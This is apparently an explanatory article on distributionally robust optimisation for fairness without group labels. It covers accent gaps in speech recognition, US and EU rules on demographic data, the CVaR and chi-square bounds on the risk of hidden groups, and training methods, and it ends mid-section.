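# Fairness as worst-case performance across hidden groups: distributionally robust optimisation without group labels

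## Why good average accuracy can hide badly served groups

Statistical and machine-learning models are usually trained to minimise their average error on the training data. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) instead trains a model to minimise its highest average error across many reweighted versions of those data. Control engineers and economists have long used the idea to guard against mistakes in their models of the world. Since 2018 computer scientists and statisticians have also applied it to fairness, because a model can work well on average but badly for some group of people, and often nobody has recorded who belongs to that group.

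### Loss, risk and hidden groups

The loss, written $\ell(\theta; Z)$, is the penalty for one prediction. Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and $Z$ for one data point, such as a recording together with its correct transcript. In classification the loss is often 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The risk is the expected loss over a whole population $P$:

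$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim P}[\ell(\theta; Z)]$$

Developers never see the whole population, so they minimise the average loss over their training examples. Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and most machine learning works this way.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe the population as a mixture of $K$ groups:

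$$P = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k P_k$$

The number $\alpha_k$ is the share of group $k$ in the population, and $P_k$ is the distribution of data within that group. The developer knows neither the shares nor the distributions. The number of groups is unknown too, and so is the group of any particular person. A group of this kind is a latent subpopulation, or hidden group. Each has its own risk, $R_k(\theta)$, which is the expected loss among its members, and the worst-group risk is the highest of these:

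$$R_{\max}(\theta) = \max_k R_k(\theta)$$

The overall risk is the average of the group risks weighted by group size, so a small group has little effect on it. Hashimoto and colleagues call the combination of low overall risk and high worst-group risk "representation disparity", and use it as their definition of unfairness.

### What an average conceals

Suppose that 90% of a speech recogniser's users have a common accent and 10% have a rarer one. Recogniser A gets 4% of words wrong for the majority and 30% for the minority. Its average error is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 30% = 6.6%, which looks respectable. Recogniser B gets 6% wrong for the majority and 14% for the minority, an average of 6.8%. ERM selects A because its average is 0.2 points lower, although B would more than halve the minority's errors while adding two errors per hundred words for the majority. The majority is nine times larger,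 so a one-point change in its error rate affects the average as much as a nine-point change in the minority's.

A good average also puts only a loose limit on a group's risk. If losses cannot be negative, a group with share $\alpha_k$ has a risk of at most $R/\alpha_k$, where $R$ is the average risk. A recogniser with an average error of 6.6% could therefore have an error of 66% for a tenth of the population and no errors for the rest.

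Training can produce such an imbalance even when neither group is harder to predict than the other. Hashimoto and colleagues discuss a toy problem in which a model must guess one number $\theta$ for everybody. Members of one group have the value −1, members of the other +1, and the loss is the squared distance $(\theta - Z)^2$. Their groups are equal in size, but if the −1 group made up 90% of the population, ERM would return the overall mean, −0.8. The majority's loss would then be 0.04 and the minority's 3.24, which is 81 times as much, and the average would be 0.36. Guessing 0 instead would lower the worst-group risk from 3.24 to 1 but raise the average from 0.36 to 1.

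### Accents in speech recognition

Hashimoto and colleagues open with the example of speech recognition, which researchers have since documented in detail. The usual measure is the word error rate, roughly the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. In 2020 Koenecke and colleagues found that five commercial systems had an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) recounts that the gap persisted on a matched subset of identical phrases.

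Such gaps have mostly persisted as models and datasets have grown. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 prominent systems, released between 2021 and 2025 by developers including OpenAI, Meta, Google and NVIDIA, on eight sets of recordings with labelled English accents. For each set they compared a standard accent (Mainstream US or Standard Southern British English) with the accent that had the highest average error. Averaged over the systems, the gap in error ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English in one British corpus, to 26 points, for Vietnamese-accented speakers reading from *The Little Prince*. The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. In one of those, the system that did best on the worst-served accent still had a gap of 10 points, and in the other the gap widened again with the latest releases.

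Progress was also less secure for the minority accents. Meta's MMS, a 2023 model built to cover more than a thousand languages, came after a version of OpenAI's Whisper, but its error rate on one list of sentences was 65 points higher for English speakers with a Nkore accent (Nkore is a Ugandan language). The reversals for Mainstream US English were considerably smaller. The size of the gaps may be partly due to chance, because Metzger and colleagues picked the worst accent, from sets of up to 22, after seeing the results. However, any worst-group measure selects a group this way, and the developers' own benchmarks mostly leave out the accents tested.

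Those benchmarks show how an average can hide a small group's errors. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 evaluations in the developers' technical reports, 12 of which considered accent diversity to at least some extent. In VoxPopuli, a multilingual speech corpus, the English recordings with European accents make up 29 of 1,800 transcribed hours, or 1.6%. An error rate of 50% on those recordings would add 0.8 points to the corpus average.

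Gaps also appear among American speakers. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) tested four commercial recognisers on English from the Pacific Northwest. Mean word error rates were 15% for Caucasian American speakers, 20% for African American speakers, 21% for members of the Yakama people and 23% for ChicanX speakers, the study's term for people of Mexican American background. The worst-served group differed between products. Google's system did worst on African American speakers, at 26%. IBM's had a 21% error rate for both African American and Caucasian American speakers but 35% for ChicanX speakers, so checking it only for the gap that Koenecke and colleagues made famous would have missed the higher error rate for ChicanX speakers.

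### Why the labels are missing

All of these findings depend on a record of who the speakers were. Hashimoto and colleagues say that operators of real services usually lack that information because they do not ask users for sensitive details or cannot tell in advance which groups need protection. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, add privacy and legal restrictions as reasons, citing the rule that lenders in the United States may ask applicants about race only to demonstrate compliance with anti-discrimination regulation.

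That description is still roughly right in late 2026, though the exceptions are more specific. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a creditor may not ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, except to test its own compliance, and then it must tell applicants that they need not answer (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*). But lenders must request demographic information for monitoring purposes when a loan is secured on the applicant's home. Small-business lenders must start collecting similar data on 1 January 2028, without the detailed race and ethnicity categories of the rule's earlier version, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Narrower Version of Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule*. A mortgage lender may therefore hold group labels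 that a car-loan or credit-card lender normally does not.

A large revision of Regulation B in 2026 kept the ban on asking but removed the "effects test", or disparate-impact rule, as Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains. Under that rule, a lending practice could be unlawful because of its results for a group, whatever the lender intended. The change took effect on 21 July. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged the revision in federal court on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them. Unless the challenge succeeds, lenders have one less reason to look for disparities that are already hard to see without group labels.

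European law has moved towards allowing the labels, within limits. The EU's AI Act had let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, exceptionally, to detect and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended that permission to organisations that deploy such systems and to systems outside the high-risk class, because legislators reasoned that harmful bias can also come from them. The new Article 4a, which replaced Article 10(5) and has been in force since 27 July 2026, applies only where the processing is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Other conditions, listed in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the official text, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), include strict access controls, no transfer to other parties, and deletion once the developer has corrected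 the bias. For deployers and for systems outside the high-risk class, the article creates no obligation to look for bias. It may even discourage collecting labels where label-free methods work, since a developer who can correct a bias without sensitive data will struggle to show that the data were necessary.

Groups that nobody thought to define would still have no labels if the law changed. Metzger and colleagues chose 39 candidate datasets because they contained multiple accents, but found that several had no accent annotations. Combining traits also multiplies the number of groups. For example, 22 accents, two sexes and four age bands make 176 groups. *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) notes that only a few studies of bias in speech recognition consider such combinations.

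### A ceiling on loss, and how it differs from parity

Much of the fairness literature aims at equality between known groups. Equalised odds requires a classifier to have the same true-positive and false-positive rates in every group. Limits on disparate impact compare how often a model selects members of different groups, for example for a loan or a job. Calibration requires events predicted with 70% probability to happen 70% of the time in each group. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that these rules need group labels and suit classification, which makes them hard to apply to speech recognition or text generation. According to *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, the usual assumption in work on speech is parity of error rates, which also requires knowing the groups.

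Other researchers have loosened the requirement for group labels. Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012 that a model should treat similar individuals similarly, which requires an agreed measure of similarity but no groups. Later proposals protect many subgroups at once, using a list of protected features to define them. Hashimoto and colleagues object that for many real tasks nobody can specify either the similarity measure or a list of features that would capture the hidden groups.

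*Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018; journal version 2021) uses "uniform performance" in a weaker sense than equal performance. The aim is to make the highest expected loss as low as possible across all distributions close enough to the one that produced the data, including those of hidden groups. Losses below that maximum may differ. For example, a third recogniser, C, that gets 15% of words wrong for both accents satisfies error-rate parity exactly. B has a gap of 8 points between the accents, but both groups are better off with it. B is also better by the worst-case criterion, since its worst-group risk is 14% and C's is 15%. In the toy problem with one number to guess, equalising the groups' losses and minimising the worst loss give the same answer, because any gain for one group is a loss for the other.

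People who care about equality for its own sake will find the ceiling too permissive. A recogniser with errors of 2% and 14% has the same worst-group risk as B but a wider gap between groups. The ceiling also limits only prediction errors, not differences in the decisions people receive. A credit model could predict repayment accurately in every group and still approve applicants from those groups at very different rates. Anyone concerned about approval rates needs another criterion and, generally, group labels.

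In 2018, Hashimoto and colleagues, and separately Duchi and Namkoong, set out to train models so that the highest risk of any sufficiently large group is as low as possible, without knowing who belongs to which group. Hashimoto and colleagues connect this aim with John Rawls's difference principle, which judges an arrangement by how the worst-off fare, and with the worry that badly served users will leave and stop contributing data. Groups need a minimum size because otherwise a group could consist of the one person for whom the model fails. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong therefore fix a minimum group share, $\alpha$, and seek to protect every group at least that big. Nobody can compute the worst-group risk without group labels, so a usable method has to minimise an upper bound on it that can be calculated without them.

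## How an uncertainty set covers every group above a minimum size

DRO bounds the risk of every hidden group above a minimum size by reweighting the population. A group's risk is the average loss when its members' data get more weight and everyone else's get none. If the group makes up a tenth of the population, its members get ten times their usual weight, and members of larger groups get less. So a model with a low average loss under every reweighting that gives no one more than ten times their usual weight has a low risk for every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, even when the group labels are missing.

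### The DRO problem

Let $Q$ be a distribution over the same data points as the population $P$, but in different proportions. The density ratio $L(z) = \frac{dQ}{dP}(z)$ is the factor by which $Q$ raises or lowers the weight of the data point $z$. A ratio of 3 triples the weight and a ratio of 0 removes the point. Ratios cannot be negative, and their average over $P$ is 1, because the new weights must still add up to 100%. The expected loss under $Q$ is a weighted average over the original population:

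$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta; Z)] = \mathbb{E}_P[L(Z)\,\ell(\theta; Z)]$$

An uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ is a collection of such distributions. (Operations researchers often say "ambiguity set", as does the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024).) DRO chooses the model whose highest expected loss over the set is lowest:

$$\min_\theta \; R_{\mathcal{U}}(\theta), \qquad R_{\mathcal{U}}(\theta) = \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta; Z)]$$

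The symbol sup means the maximum, or the least upper bound if no single distribution reaches it. If $\mathcal{U}$ contains only $P$, the problem reduces to minimising average loss. If it also contains $P_k$, the distribution of data within group $k$, then $R_k(\theta) \le R_{\mathcal{U}}(\theta)$ for every model $\theta$. Minimising $R_{\mathcal{U}}(\theta)$ therefore gives the lowest upper bound on $R_k(\theta)$ that the set can guarantee, as Duchi and Namkoong point out. The remaining task is to choose a set that is certain to contain $P_k$ even though $P_k$ is unknown.

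### Why size limits the density ratio

Suppose that group $k$ has a share $\alpha_k$ of the population, and that this share is at least $\alpha$. Write $P_{\text{rest}}$ for the distribution of everyone else's data. Then

$$P = \alpha_k P_k + (1 - \alpha_k) P_{\text{rest}}$$

Take any set $A$ of data points, such as all recordings of a particular phrase. The rest of the population can add to the probability of $A$ but cannot subtract from it, so $P(A) \ge \alpha_k P_k(A)$. Dividing by $\alpha_k$ gives

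$$P_k(A) \le \frac{P(A)}{\alpha_k} \le \frac{P(A)}{\alpha}$$

This holds for every set $A$, so the group's density ratio is at most $1/\alpha$ everywhere, except perhaps on a set of data points with probability zero. Let $\mathcal{U}_\alpha$ be the set of all distributions whose density ratio never exceeds $1/\alpha$. This set contains $P_k$, so the highest expected loss over it is at least $R_k(\theta)$.

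The same result follows from Bayes' rule. The density ratio of the group at $z$ equals the probability that a person with data $z$ belongs to the group, divided by the group's share $\alpha_k$. A probability is at most 1, so the ratio is at most $1/\alpha_k$. If a tenth of users have a certain accent, the ratio is 10 for a recording that could only have come from one of them and 1 for a recording that gives no clue to the speaker's accent.

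The proof does not depend on how many groups there are, whether they overlap or what defines them. One set therefore covers accents, age bands and all their combinations, provided each combination is large enough. If the 176 combinations of accent, sex and age mentioned earlier were equal in size, each would have a share of about 0.57%. Covering them would require $\alpha$ to be that small, and the set would then include reweightings that multiply the weight of some data points by 176.

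Conversely, every $Q$ in $\mathcal{U}_\alpha$ is the distribution of some possible group. If each person with data $z$ is enrolled in a group with probability $\alpha L(z)$, which is never above 1, the group makes up a fraction $\alpha$ of the population and its data have the distribution $Q$. Duchi and Namkoong state that $\mathcal{U}_\alpha$ consists of exactly those distributions that could belong to a subpopulation with a share of at least $\alpha$. A smaller set would therefore leave some possible group unprotected. Most of these possible groups are not communities that anyone would recognise, which is one reason the bound can be loose for the groups that people care about.

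### The average loss of the worst-off fraction

The worst distribution in $\mathcal{U}_\alpha$ gives the fraction $\alpha$ of the population with the highest losses $1/\alpha$ times its usual weight, the most the cap allows. That fraction then carries 100% of the weight, so the highest expected loss over the set is the average loss within it, known as the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$. CVaR comes from finance, where it describes an investment's average loss in the worst few per cent of outcomes.

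*Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) gives the formula for CVaR on a finite sample. With ten training examples and $\alpha = 0.25$, the worst-off fraction is two and a half examples, so the two highest losses each get 40% of the weight and the third-highest gets the remaining 20%. With $n$ examples and $\alpha \le 1/n$, CVaR is the highest loss in the sample.

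A second formula for CVaR, its dual, replaces the search over distributions with a search over a single number $\eta$, the threshold:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta) = \min_{\eta} \left\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell(\theta; Z) - \eta)_+\big] \right\}$$

Here $(x)_+$ means $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. To see why the formula gives an upper bound, take any $\eta$ and any $Q$ in $\mathcal{U}_\alpha$:

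$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \eta + \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell - \eta] \;\le\; \eta + \mathbb{E}_P\big[L\,(\ell - \eta)_+\big] \;\le\; \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell - \eta)_+\big]$$

The first inequality replaces negative values with 0, which can only raise an average. The second replaces $L$ with its cap. Every threshold $\eta$ therefore gives an upper bound on the risk of every group in the set, and minimising over $\eta$ gives the lowest of these bounds. A small increase in $\eta$ raises the first term of the dual formula by the same amount and lowers the second by that amount times $1/\alpha$ times the fraction of people whose loss is above $\eta$. The two changes cancel when that fraction equals $\alpha$, so the best threshold is the loss that separates the worst-off fraction $\alpha$ from everyone else. Losses below it do not affect the bound.

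The dual turns a minimum over models of a maximum over distributions into one minimisation over $\theta$ and $\eta$ together. If the loss is convex in $\theta$, the joint problem is convex too. The dual also improves on the bound from the previous section, which capped a group's risk at the average risk divided by the group's share. That bound is the dual objective at $\eta = 0$, so it cannot be lower than the minimum over $\eta$.

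Suppose that a model has a loss of 0 for 80% of people, 1 for 10% and 2 for the other 10%. The average loss is 0.30. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the worst-off fifth consists of everyone with a loss of 1 or 2, and CVaR is 1.50. The dual agrees. For any threshold between 0 and 1 it gives

$$\eta + 5 \times \big[0.1\,(1 - \eta) + 0.1\,(2 - \eta)\big] = \eta + 1.5 - \eta = 1.5$$

All these thresholds give a ceiling of 1.50 because the same 20% of people have losses above each of them (or, at a threshold of 1, losses above or equal to it). A threshold of 1.5 gives 1.75, a valid but higher ceiling. So no group that makes up at least a fifth of this population can have a risk above 1.50, whoever its members are. A group half that size can, since it might consist of the people with a loss of 2. The bound also holds when many people share the same loss, as they do here. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution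 for Agent Harnesses* (2026), a recent paper that uses the result to protect subgroups, notes that it does not require assuming that such ties are absent.

### Limiting the variance of the weights

CVaR limits the largest density ratio. The chi-square divergence instead measures how far the ratios spread around their average of 1:

$$D_{\chi^2}(Q \,\|\, P) = \mathbb{E}_P\big[(L - 1)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_P[L^2] - 1$$

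This is the variance of the density ratio. Hashimoto and colleagues use the formula above, as does *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026). Duchi and Namkoong put ½ in front, as do Levy and colleagues, so a radius of 2 in their units is a variance of 4. All chi-square radii below are variances.

The chi-square ball of radius $r$ contains every reweighting whose density ratio has a variance of at most $r$. To find a radius that covers all groups with a share of at least $\alpha$, start from the fact that their density ratios are at most $1/\alpha$. Then $L^2 \le L/\alpha$ at every data point. Since $L$ averages 1, the average of $L^2$ is at most $1/\alpha$, and the variance is at most

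$$r = \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1$$

Levy and colleagues give this argument in an appendix. (Their definition includes the ½ but their calculation omits it, so half the stated radius would be enough in their own units.) The radius can't be any smaller, because if a group consists of all the data points of a certain kind and those points make up exactly a fraction $\alpha$ of the population, its density ratio is $1/\alpha$ on them and 0 elsewhere, and the variance equals the limit. By the same argument, a ball of radius $r$ covers every group that makes up at least $1/(1+r)$ of the population.

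The chi-square ball has a dual formula too:

$$R_{\chi^2}(\theta; r) = \min_{\eta} \left\{ \eta + \sqrt{1 + r}\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell(\theta; Z) - \eta)_+^2\big]} \right\}$$

The proof that this is an upper bound begins as it did for CVaR. The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. Here these are the root-mean-square of $L$, which is at most $\sqrt{1 + r}$, and that of the excess loss. As before, losses below the threshold drop out, but the excesses above it are now squared, so one excess of 2 counts as much as four of 1. In the worst-case distribution, each data point's weight is proportional to its excess loss, whereas CVaR gives the same extra weight to every point above the threshold.

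For the population with losses of 0, 1 and 2, the radius that goes with $\alpha = 0.2$ is 4. The best threshold turns out to be about −0.02, just below the lowest loss, so nobody drops out. In that situation the formula reduces to the average loss plus $\sqrt{r}$ times the standard deviation of the losses. Their variance is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 4 - 0.3^2 = 0.41$, and the bound is

$$0.30 + \sqrt{4 \times 0.41} = 1.58$$

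The excess over 1.50 arises because the ball also protects a group smaller than the minimum share of a fifth. The worst-case density ratios are 0.06 for people with a loss of 0, 3.19 for those with a loss of 1, and 6.31 for those with a loss of 2. The last ratio exceeds the cap of 5 that applies to groups of at least a fifth. These ratios correspond to a possible group with a share of 15.8%, made up of everyone with a loss of 2, half of those with a loss of 1 and 1% of those with a loss of 0.

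Duchi and Namkoong use a theorem from the study of financial risk to interpret such bounds in another way. Each bound is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels, using whichever weights allowed by the ball give the highest average. In the example, 62.5% of the weight falls on the worst-off fifth (average loss 1.50), 31.2% on the worst-off tenth (2.00) and 6.3% on the whole population (0.30), which again gives 1.58. A developer who is unsure of the minimum group share may like that the bound takes several sizes into account. Hashimoto and colleagues chose the chi-square ball because it was straightforward to optimise and did better in their experiments than other balls of the same general type.

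### A larger radius in common use

Hashimoto and colleagues use a radius of $(1/\alpha - 1)^2$ instead of $1/\alpha - 1$. They arrive at it by bounding the squared deviation $(L-1)^2$ at each data point separately. If $L$ lies between 0 and $1/\alpha$, and $\alpha$ is at most ½, the largest possible deviation from 1 is $1/\alpha - 1$. Squaring it gives their radius. But the ratio cannot be at its maximum everywhere and still average 1, and the calculation ignores this. For small groups the difference is large:

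| Minimum group share $\alpha$ | Radius $1/\alpha - 1$ | Radius $(1/\alpha - 1)^2$ | Smallest group share that the squared radius covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 20% | 4 | 16 | 5.9% |
| 10% | 9 | 81 | 1.2% |
| 1% | 99 | 9,801 | 0.01% |

With $\alpha = 0.2$ and a radius of 16, the bound in the example is 2.00, the highest loss that anyone suffers. Any radius of 9 or more gives the same bound, because the ball then contains the distribution of the tenth of the population with a loss of 2. The bound is valid, but a developer learns no more from it about groups that make up a fifth of the population than from the maximum loss.

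For groups that make up more than half the population, the squared radius is too small. If 80% of people have a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0, the majority's risk is 1, but the squared radius of 0.0625 gives a bound of only 0.9. This does no harm in practice, because Hashimoto and colleagues set the radius from the smallest group's share of the population, which is at most half when there are two or more groups.

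Their dual formula inflates the radius again. Its constant is $\sqrt{2(1/\alpha - 1)^2 + 1}$, but the 2 is correct only if the divergence is defined with a factor of ½, which their definition lacks. Anyone who implements the formula as printed gets a radius of 32 for $\alpha = 0.2$. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) uses the ½ consistently and arrives at $\sqrt{(1/\alpha - 1)^2 + 1}$. It also states that the worst-group risk is at most CVaR, which is at most the chi-square risk. This ordering also holds for the smaller radius $1/\alpha - 1$, because the ball of that radius contains all of $\mathcal{U}_\alpha$.

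*Fairness in Survival Analysis with Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), which concerns models that predict the time until an event such as death, still uses the squared radius and gives $\alpha = 0.1$ as an example. A developer who chooses that value protects groups as small as 1.2% of the population. The nominal value of $\alpha$ can therefore be a misleading guide to how cautious a method is, and extra protection usually reduces average performance.

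### The Cressie–Read family

CVaR and the chi-square ball belong to one family of uncertainty sets, which takes its name from the statisticians Cressie and Read. Duchi and Namkoong base most of their theory on it. For a number $k > 1$, they measure the distance between $Q$ and $P$ as the average over $P$ of

$$f_k(L) = \frac{L^k - kL + k - 1}{k(k-1)}$$

This is 0 where $L = 1$ and grows roughly like $L^k$ for large ratios. A higher $k$ therefore penalises extreme weights more heavily. With $k = 2$ it is the chi-square divergence, including the factor ½. Let $k_* = k/(k-1)$. For a ball of radius $\rho$ in these units, Duchi and Namkoong's dual formula is

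$$R_k(\theta; \rho) = \min_{\eta} \left\{ \eta + \big(1 + k(k-1)\rho\big)^{1/k}\; \mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell(\theta; Z) - \eta)_+^{k_*}\big]^{1/k_*} \right\}$$

For every $k$, losses below a threshold do not count, and the excess above it is raised to the power $k_*$. This power is 2 for the chi-square ball. It falls towards 1 as $k$ grows, and in the limit the formula becomes the one for CVaR. As $k$ approaches 1, the power rises without limit, and the bound is then finite only if the losses have a light enough tail. In the limiting case $k = 1$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the threshold disappears and the worst-case weights grow exponentially with the loss.

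The argument for the radius carries over. If $L \le 1/\alpha$, then $L^k \le L/\alpha^{k-1}$, so the average of $L^k$ is at most $\alpha^{1-k}$. Putting the corresponding radius into the dual formula simplifies it to

$$\min_{\eta} \left\{ \eta + \left( \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell(\theta; Z) - \eta)_+^{k_*}\big] \right)^{1/k_*} \right\}$$

Zhai and colleagues prove a covering result for the whole family with the larger radius $f_k(1/\alpha)$, which generalises the squared radius and likewise works only for small enough groups. With the smaller radius and $\alpha = 0.2$, the population with losses of 0, 1 and 2 gives these bounds:

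| Uncertainty set | Power applied to the excess loss | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR ($k = \infty$) | 1 | 1.50 |
| $k = 4$ | 4/3 | 1.53 |
| Chi-square ($k = 2$) | 2 | 1.58 |
| $k = 3/2$ | 3 | 1.64 |
| Kullback–Leibler ($k = 1$) | exponential weights | 1.77 |

All five sets contain every group with a share of at least a fifth. They differ in how many smaller groups they also include, and CVaR includes none. CVaR therefore gives the best bound if $\alpha$ is known for certain and the data are plentiful. Duchi and Namkoong leave open how to choose $k$ and the radius in general. The answer depends partly on how reliably each bound can be estimated from a finite sample.

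### From the average fit to the minimax fit

A low upper bound on group risk is not enough to tell which model DRO will select. Duchi and Namkoong work out the selected model for populations made up of several hidden groups, using CVaR. In their first example, each group $v$ has a centre $\theta_v$ and makes up a share $p_v$ of the population. Its members' data scatter around the centre with normally distributed noise, which has the same distribution in every group. The model must summarise the whole population with one point $\theta$, and the loss is half the squared distance between a member's data and $\theta$.

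At $\alpha = 1$, CVaR is the ordinary average loss, and the solution is the average of the centres weighted by group size. As $\alpha$ shrinks towards 0, the solution approaches the point that minimises the distance to the farthest centre. This minimax fit doesn't depend on group sizes, and it is the one a developer with complete group labels would choose to minimise the worst-group risk.

The toy problem from the previous section, in which 90% of people have the value −1 and 10% have +1, shows how the solution moves as $\alpha$ falls, without the noise. For $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 1, CVaR includes the whole minority and enough of the majority to make up the fraction $\alpha$. Minimising it gives $\theta = 0.2/\alpha - 1$. At $\alpha = 1$ this is the ERM solution, −0.8. At $\alpha = 0.5$ it is −0.6, and the minority's loss falls from 3.24 to 2.56. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the solution reaches the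 minimax fit, 0, and stays there for all smaller values. The minority's loss therefore falls even while $\alpha$ is well above the group's 10% share and the guarantee does not yet cover it.

With noise, the transition takes longer, because some majority members also have high losses by chance. Duchi and Namkoong's proof shows why the solution still approaches the minimax fit as $\alpha$ falls. The threshold $\eta$ rises, so only very high losses count. Under normal noise, the group whose centre is farthest from $\theta$ produces such losses far more often than any other group, and the ratio between their rates grows without limit as the threshold rises. Eventually this ratio outweighs any difference in group size, so moving $\theta$ towards the farthest centre always reduces the bound. The result holds in the limit, where $\alpha$ is far below the share of even the smallest group, so it does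 not guarantee that setting $\alpha$ equal to the minority's share will give the minimax fit.

Their second example extends the result to linear regression, with possibly infinitely many groups, each with its own coefficients $\theta_v$. Suppose there is one input, and the correct slope is 1 for 90% of people and 3 for the other 10%, with the groups otherwise alike. Ordinary least squares, which minimises the average squared error, gives a slope of 1.2, while the minimax slope is 2. The least-squares solution is the average of $\theta_v$ across the population, as Duchi and Namkoong describe it, only if the inputs have the same covariance in every group. If the minority's inputs had four times the variance, least squares would give about 1.6.

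In regression, each group's risk also includes the noise in its outcomes, which no model can remove. If the input in this example had a variance of 1 and the majority's noise variance exceeded the minority's by at least 4, the majority's risk would be at least as high as the minority's even at a slope of 1, which minimises the majority's risk. The minimax slope would therefore be 1, and the minority would get no help even though the model fits it badly.

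### When the robust and ordinary solutions coincide

In some problems DRO has nothing to trade. Suppose that a linear model is well specified, meaning that one set of coefficients $\theta_\star$ describes everyone correctly apart from random error:

$$Y = X^\top \theta_\star + \varepsilon$$

Suppose also that, whatever the input, the error is equally likely to be positive or negative and larger errors are rarer than smaller ones. Then any other coefficients shift the predictions away from the centre of the error distribution, and Duchi and Namkoong use a theorem of Anderson's to show that this raises the probability that the error will exceed any given size. The coefficients $\theta_\star$ therefore give the lowest loss at every percentile, so they minimise the average loss, the CVaR at every level and every other robust risk in the family. The same is true of the least-squares solution when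 inputs and outcomes are jointly normal with mean zero, because the prediction errors are then also normal and least squares minimises their variance.

The bound can still be high in such cases. If the errors are normal, the worst-off tenth of people have an average squared error 4.4 times that of the whole population, even with the best possible coefficients. Robust training cannot reduce this figure, because the remaining errors are due entirely to chance. It may do slightly worse than least squares on a finite sample, because its estimate of $\theta_\star$ can be less precise.

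### Moving data points instead of reweighting them

All the sets so far change how often data points occur but not their values. A Wasserstein ball, the other standard choice, contains distributions formed by moving data points to new values, and its radius limits how far they move on average. Duchi and Namkoong note that this lets the worst case include data unlike any in the original population. A Wasserstein ball therefore suits a developer who fears that recordings will come from a different microphone or that someone will tamper with images. *Contextures* (2025), a doctoral thesis on machine learning, draws a similar line between "subpopulation shift", in which every new data point could have come from the old population, and "domain generalization", in which some could not.

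Group size alone does not determine a Wasserstein radius. In the toy problem with values of −1 and +1, turning the population's distribution into the minority's means moving 90% of people a distance of 2, or 1.8 on average. If the values were −100 and +100, the average distance would be 180. The density ratio of the minority is 10 in both cases. A developer who knows only that each group makes up at least a tenth of the population can therefore choose a CVaR level or a chi-square radius that covers every group, but to choose a Wasserstein radius they would also need to know how much the groups' data differ. CVaR and chi-square sets only reweight the training population, so they cannot protect a group whose data are missing from it.

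## Training on the worst-off data, and what it costs

For small datasets, Duchi and Namkoong minimise the dual formula directly with a conic interior-point solver, a general-purpose tool for convex problems. Such solvers slow down as the numbers of examples and parameters grow, so larger problems need methods that improve the model in many small steps. Each step requires estimating which data are currently worst off, which is harder to do from a few examples than estimating an average.

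### Adjusting the model and the threshold together

For CVaR, the dual objective is an average over the data, with the threshold $\eta$ as one extra parameter, so developers can minimise it with stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train large models. At each step, the developer draws a random example and moves the model and $\eta$ slightly in the direction that lowers the objective for that example. With $\alpha = 0.1$, if the example's loss is above $\eta$, the model moves ten times as far as in ordinary training, and $\eta$ rises by nine units. If the loss is below $\eta$, the model doesn't change and $\eta$ falls by one unit. The rises and falls balance when a tenth of the examples have losses above $\eta$, as the formula requires.

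Most examples therefore have no effect on the model, and the few others cause large, erratic steps. Asness, Keith and colleagues (2026), in *Exponential Adaptive Smoothing and Importance Sampling for Optimization of the Conditional Value-at-Risk*, give this as one of two reasons why the method is slow. The other is that the gradient jumps at the threshold, where the formula has a kink. The starting value of $\eta$ also matters, because a low one makes far too many examples count as worst-off. In a portfolio problem, *Safe Start* (2026) treats the average loss as an unsafe starting value and about twice the loss at which the tail begins as a safe one.

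The method works less well for the chi-square ball. Its dual formula contains the square root of an average, so the gradient from a single example is not correct on average. A longer version removes the square root but adds a second auxiliary variable, which appears as a divisor and makes the steps unstable. Levy and colleagues cite an earlier report that this version fails to converge in practice.

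### Finding the worst weights first

The alternative is to compute the worst-case weights for the current model and then take a gradient step on the reweighted data. For CVaR the weights follow from sorting the losses. For the chi-square ball each weight is proportional to the excess of the loss over $\eta$, and Duchi and Namkoong find the right $\eta$ by bisection. A higher threshold concentrates the weight on fewer examples and so raises the variance of the weights. The algorithm tries a threshold, checks whether the variance is above or below the radius, and halves the search interval until the two agree. With worst-case weights $q_i^*$, the gradient of the robust risk is

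$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i^* \, \nabla \ell(\theta; Z_i)$$

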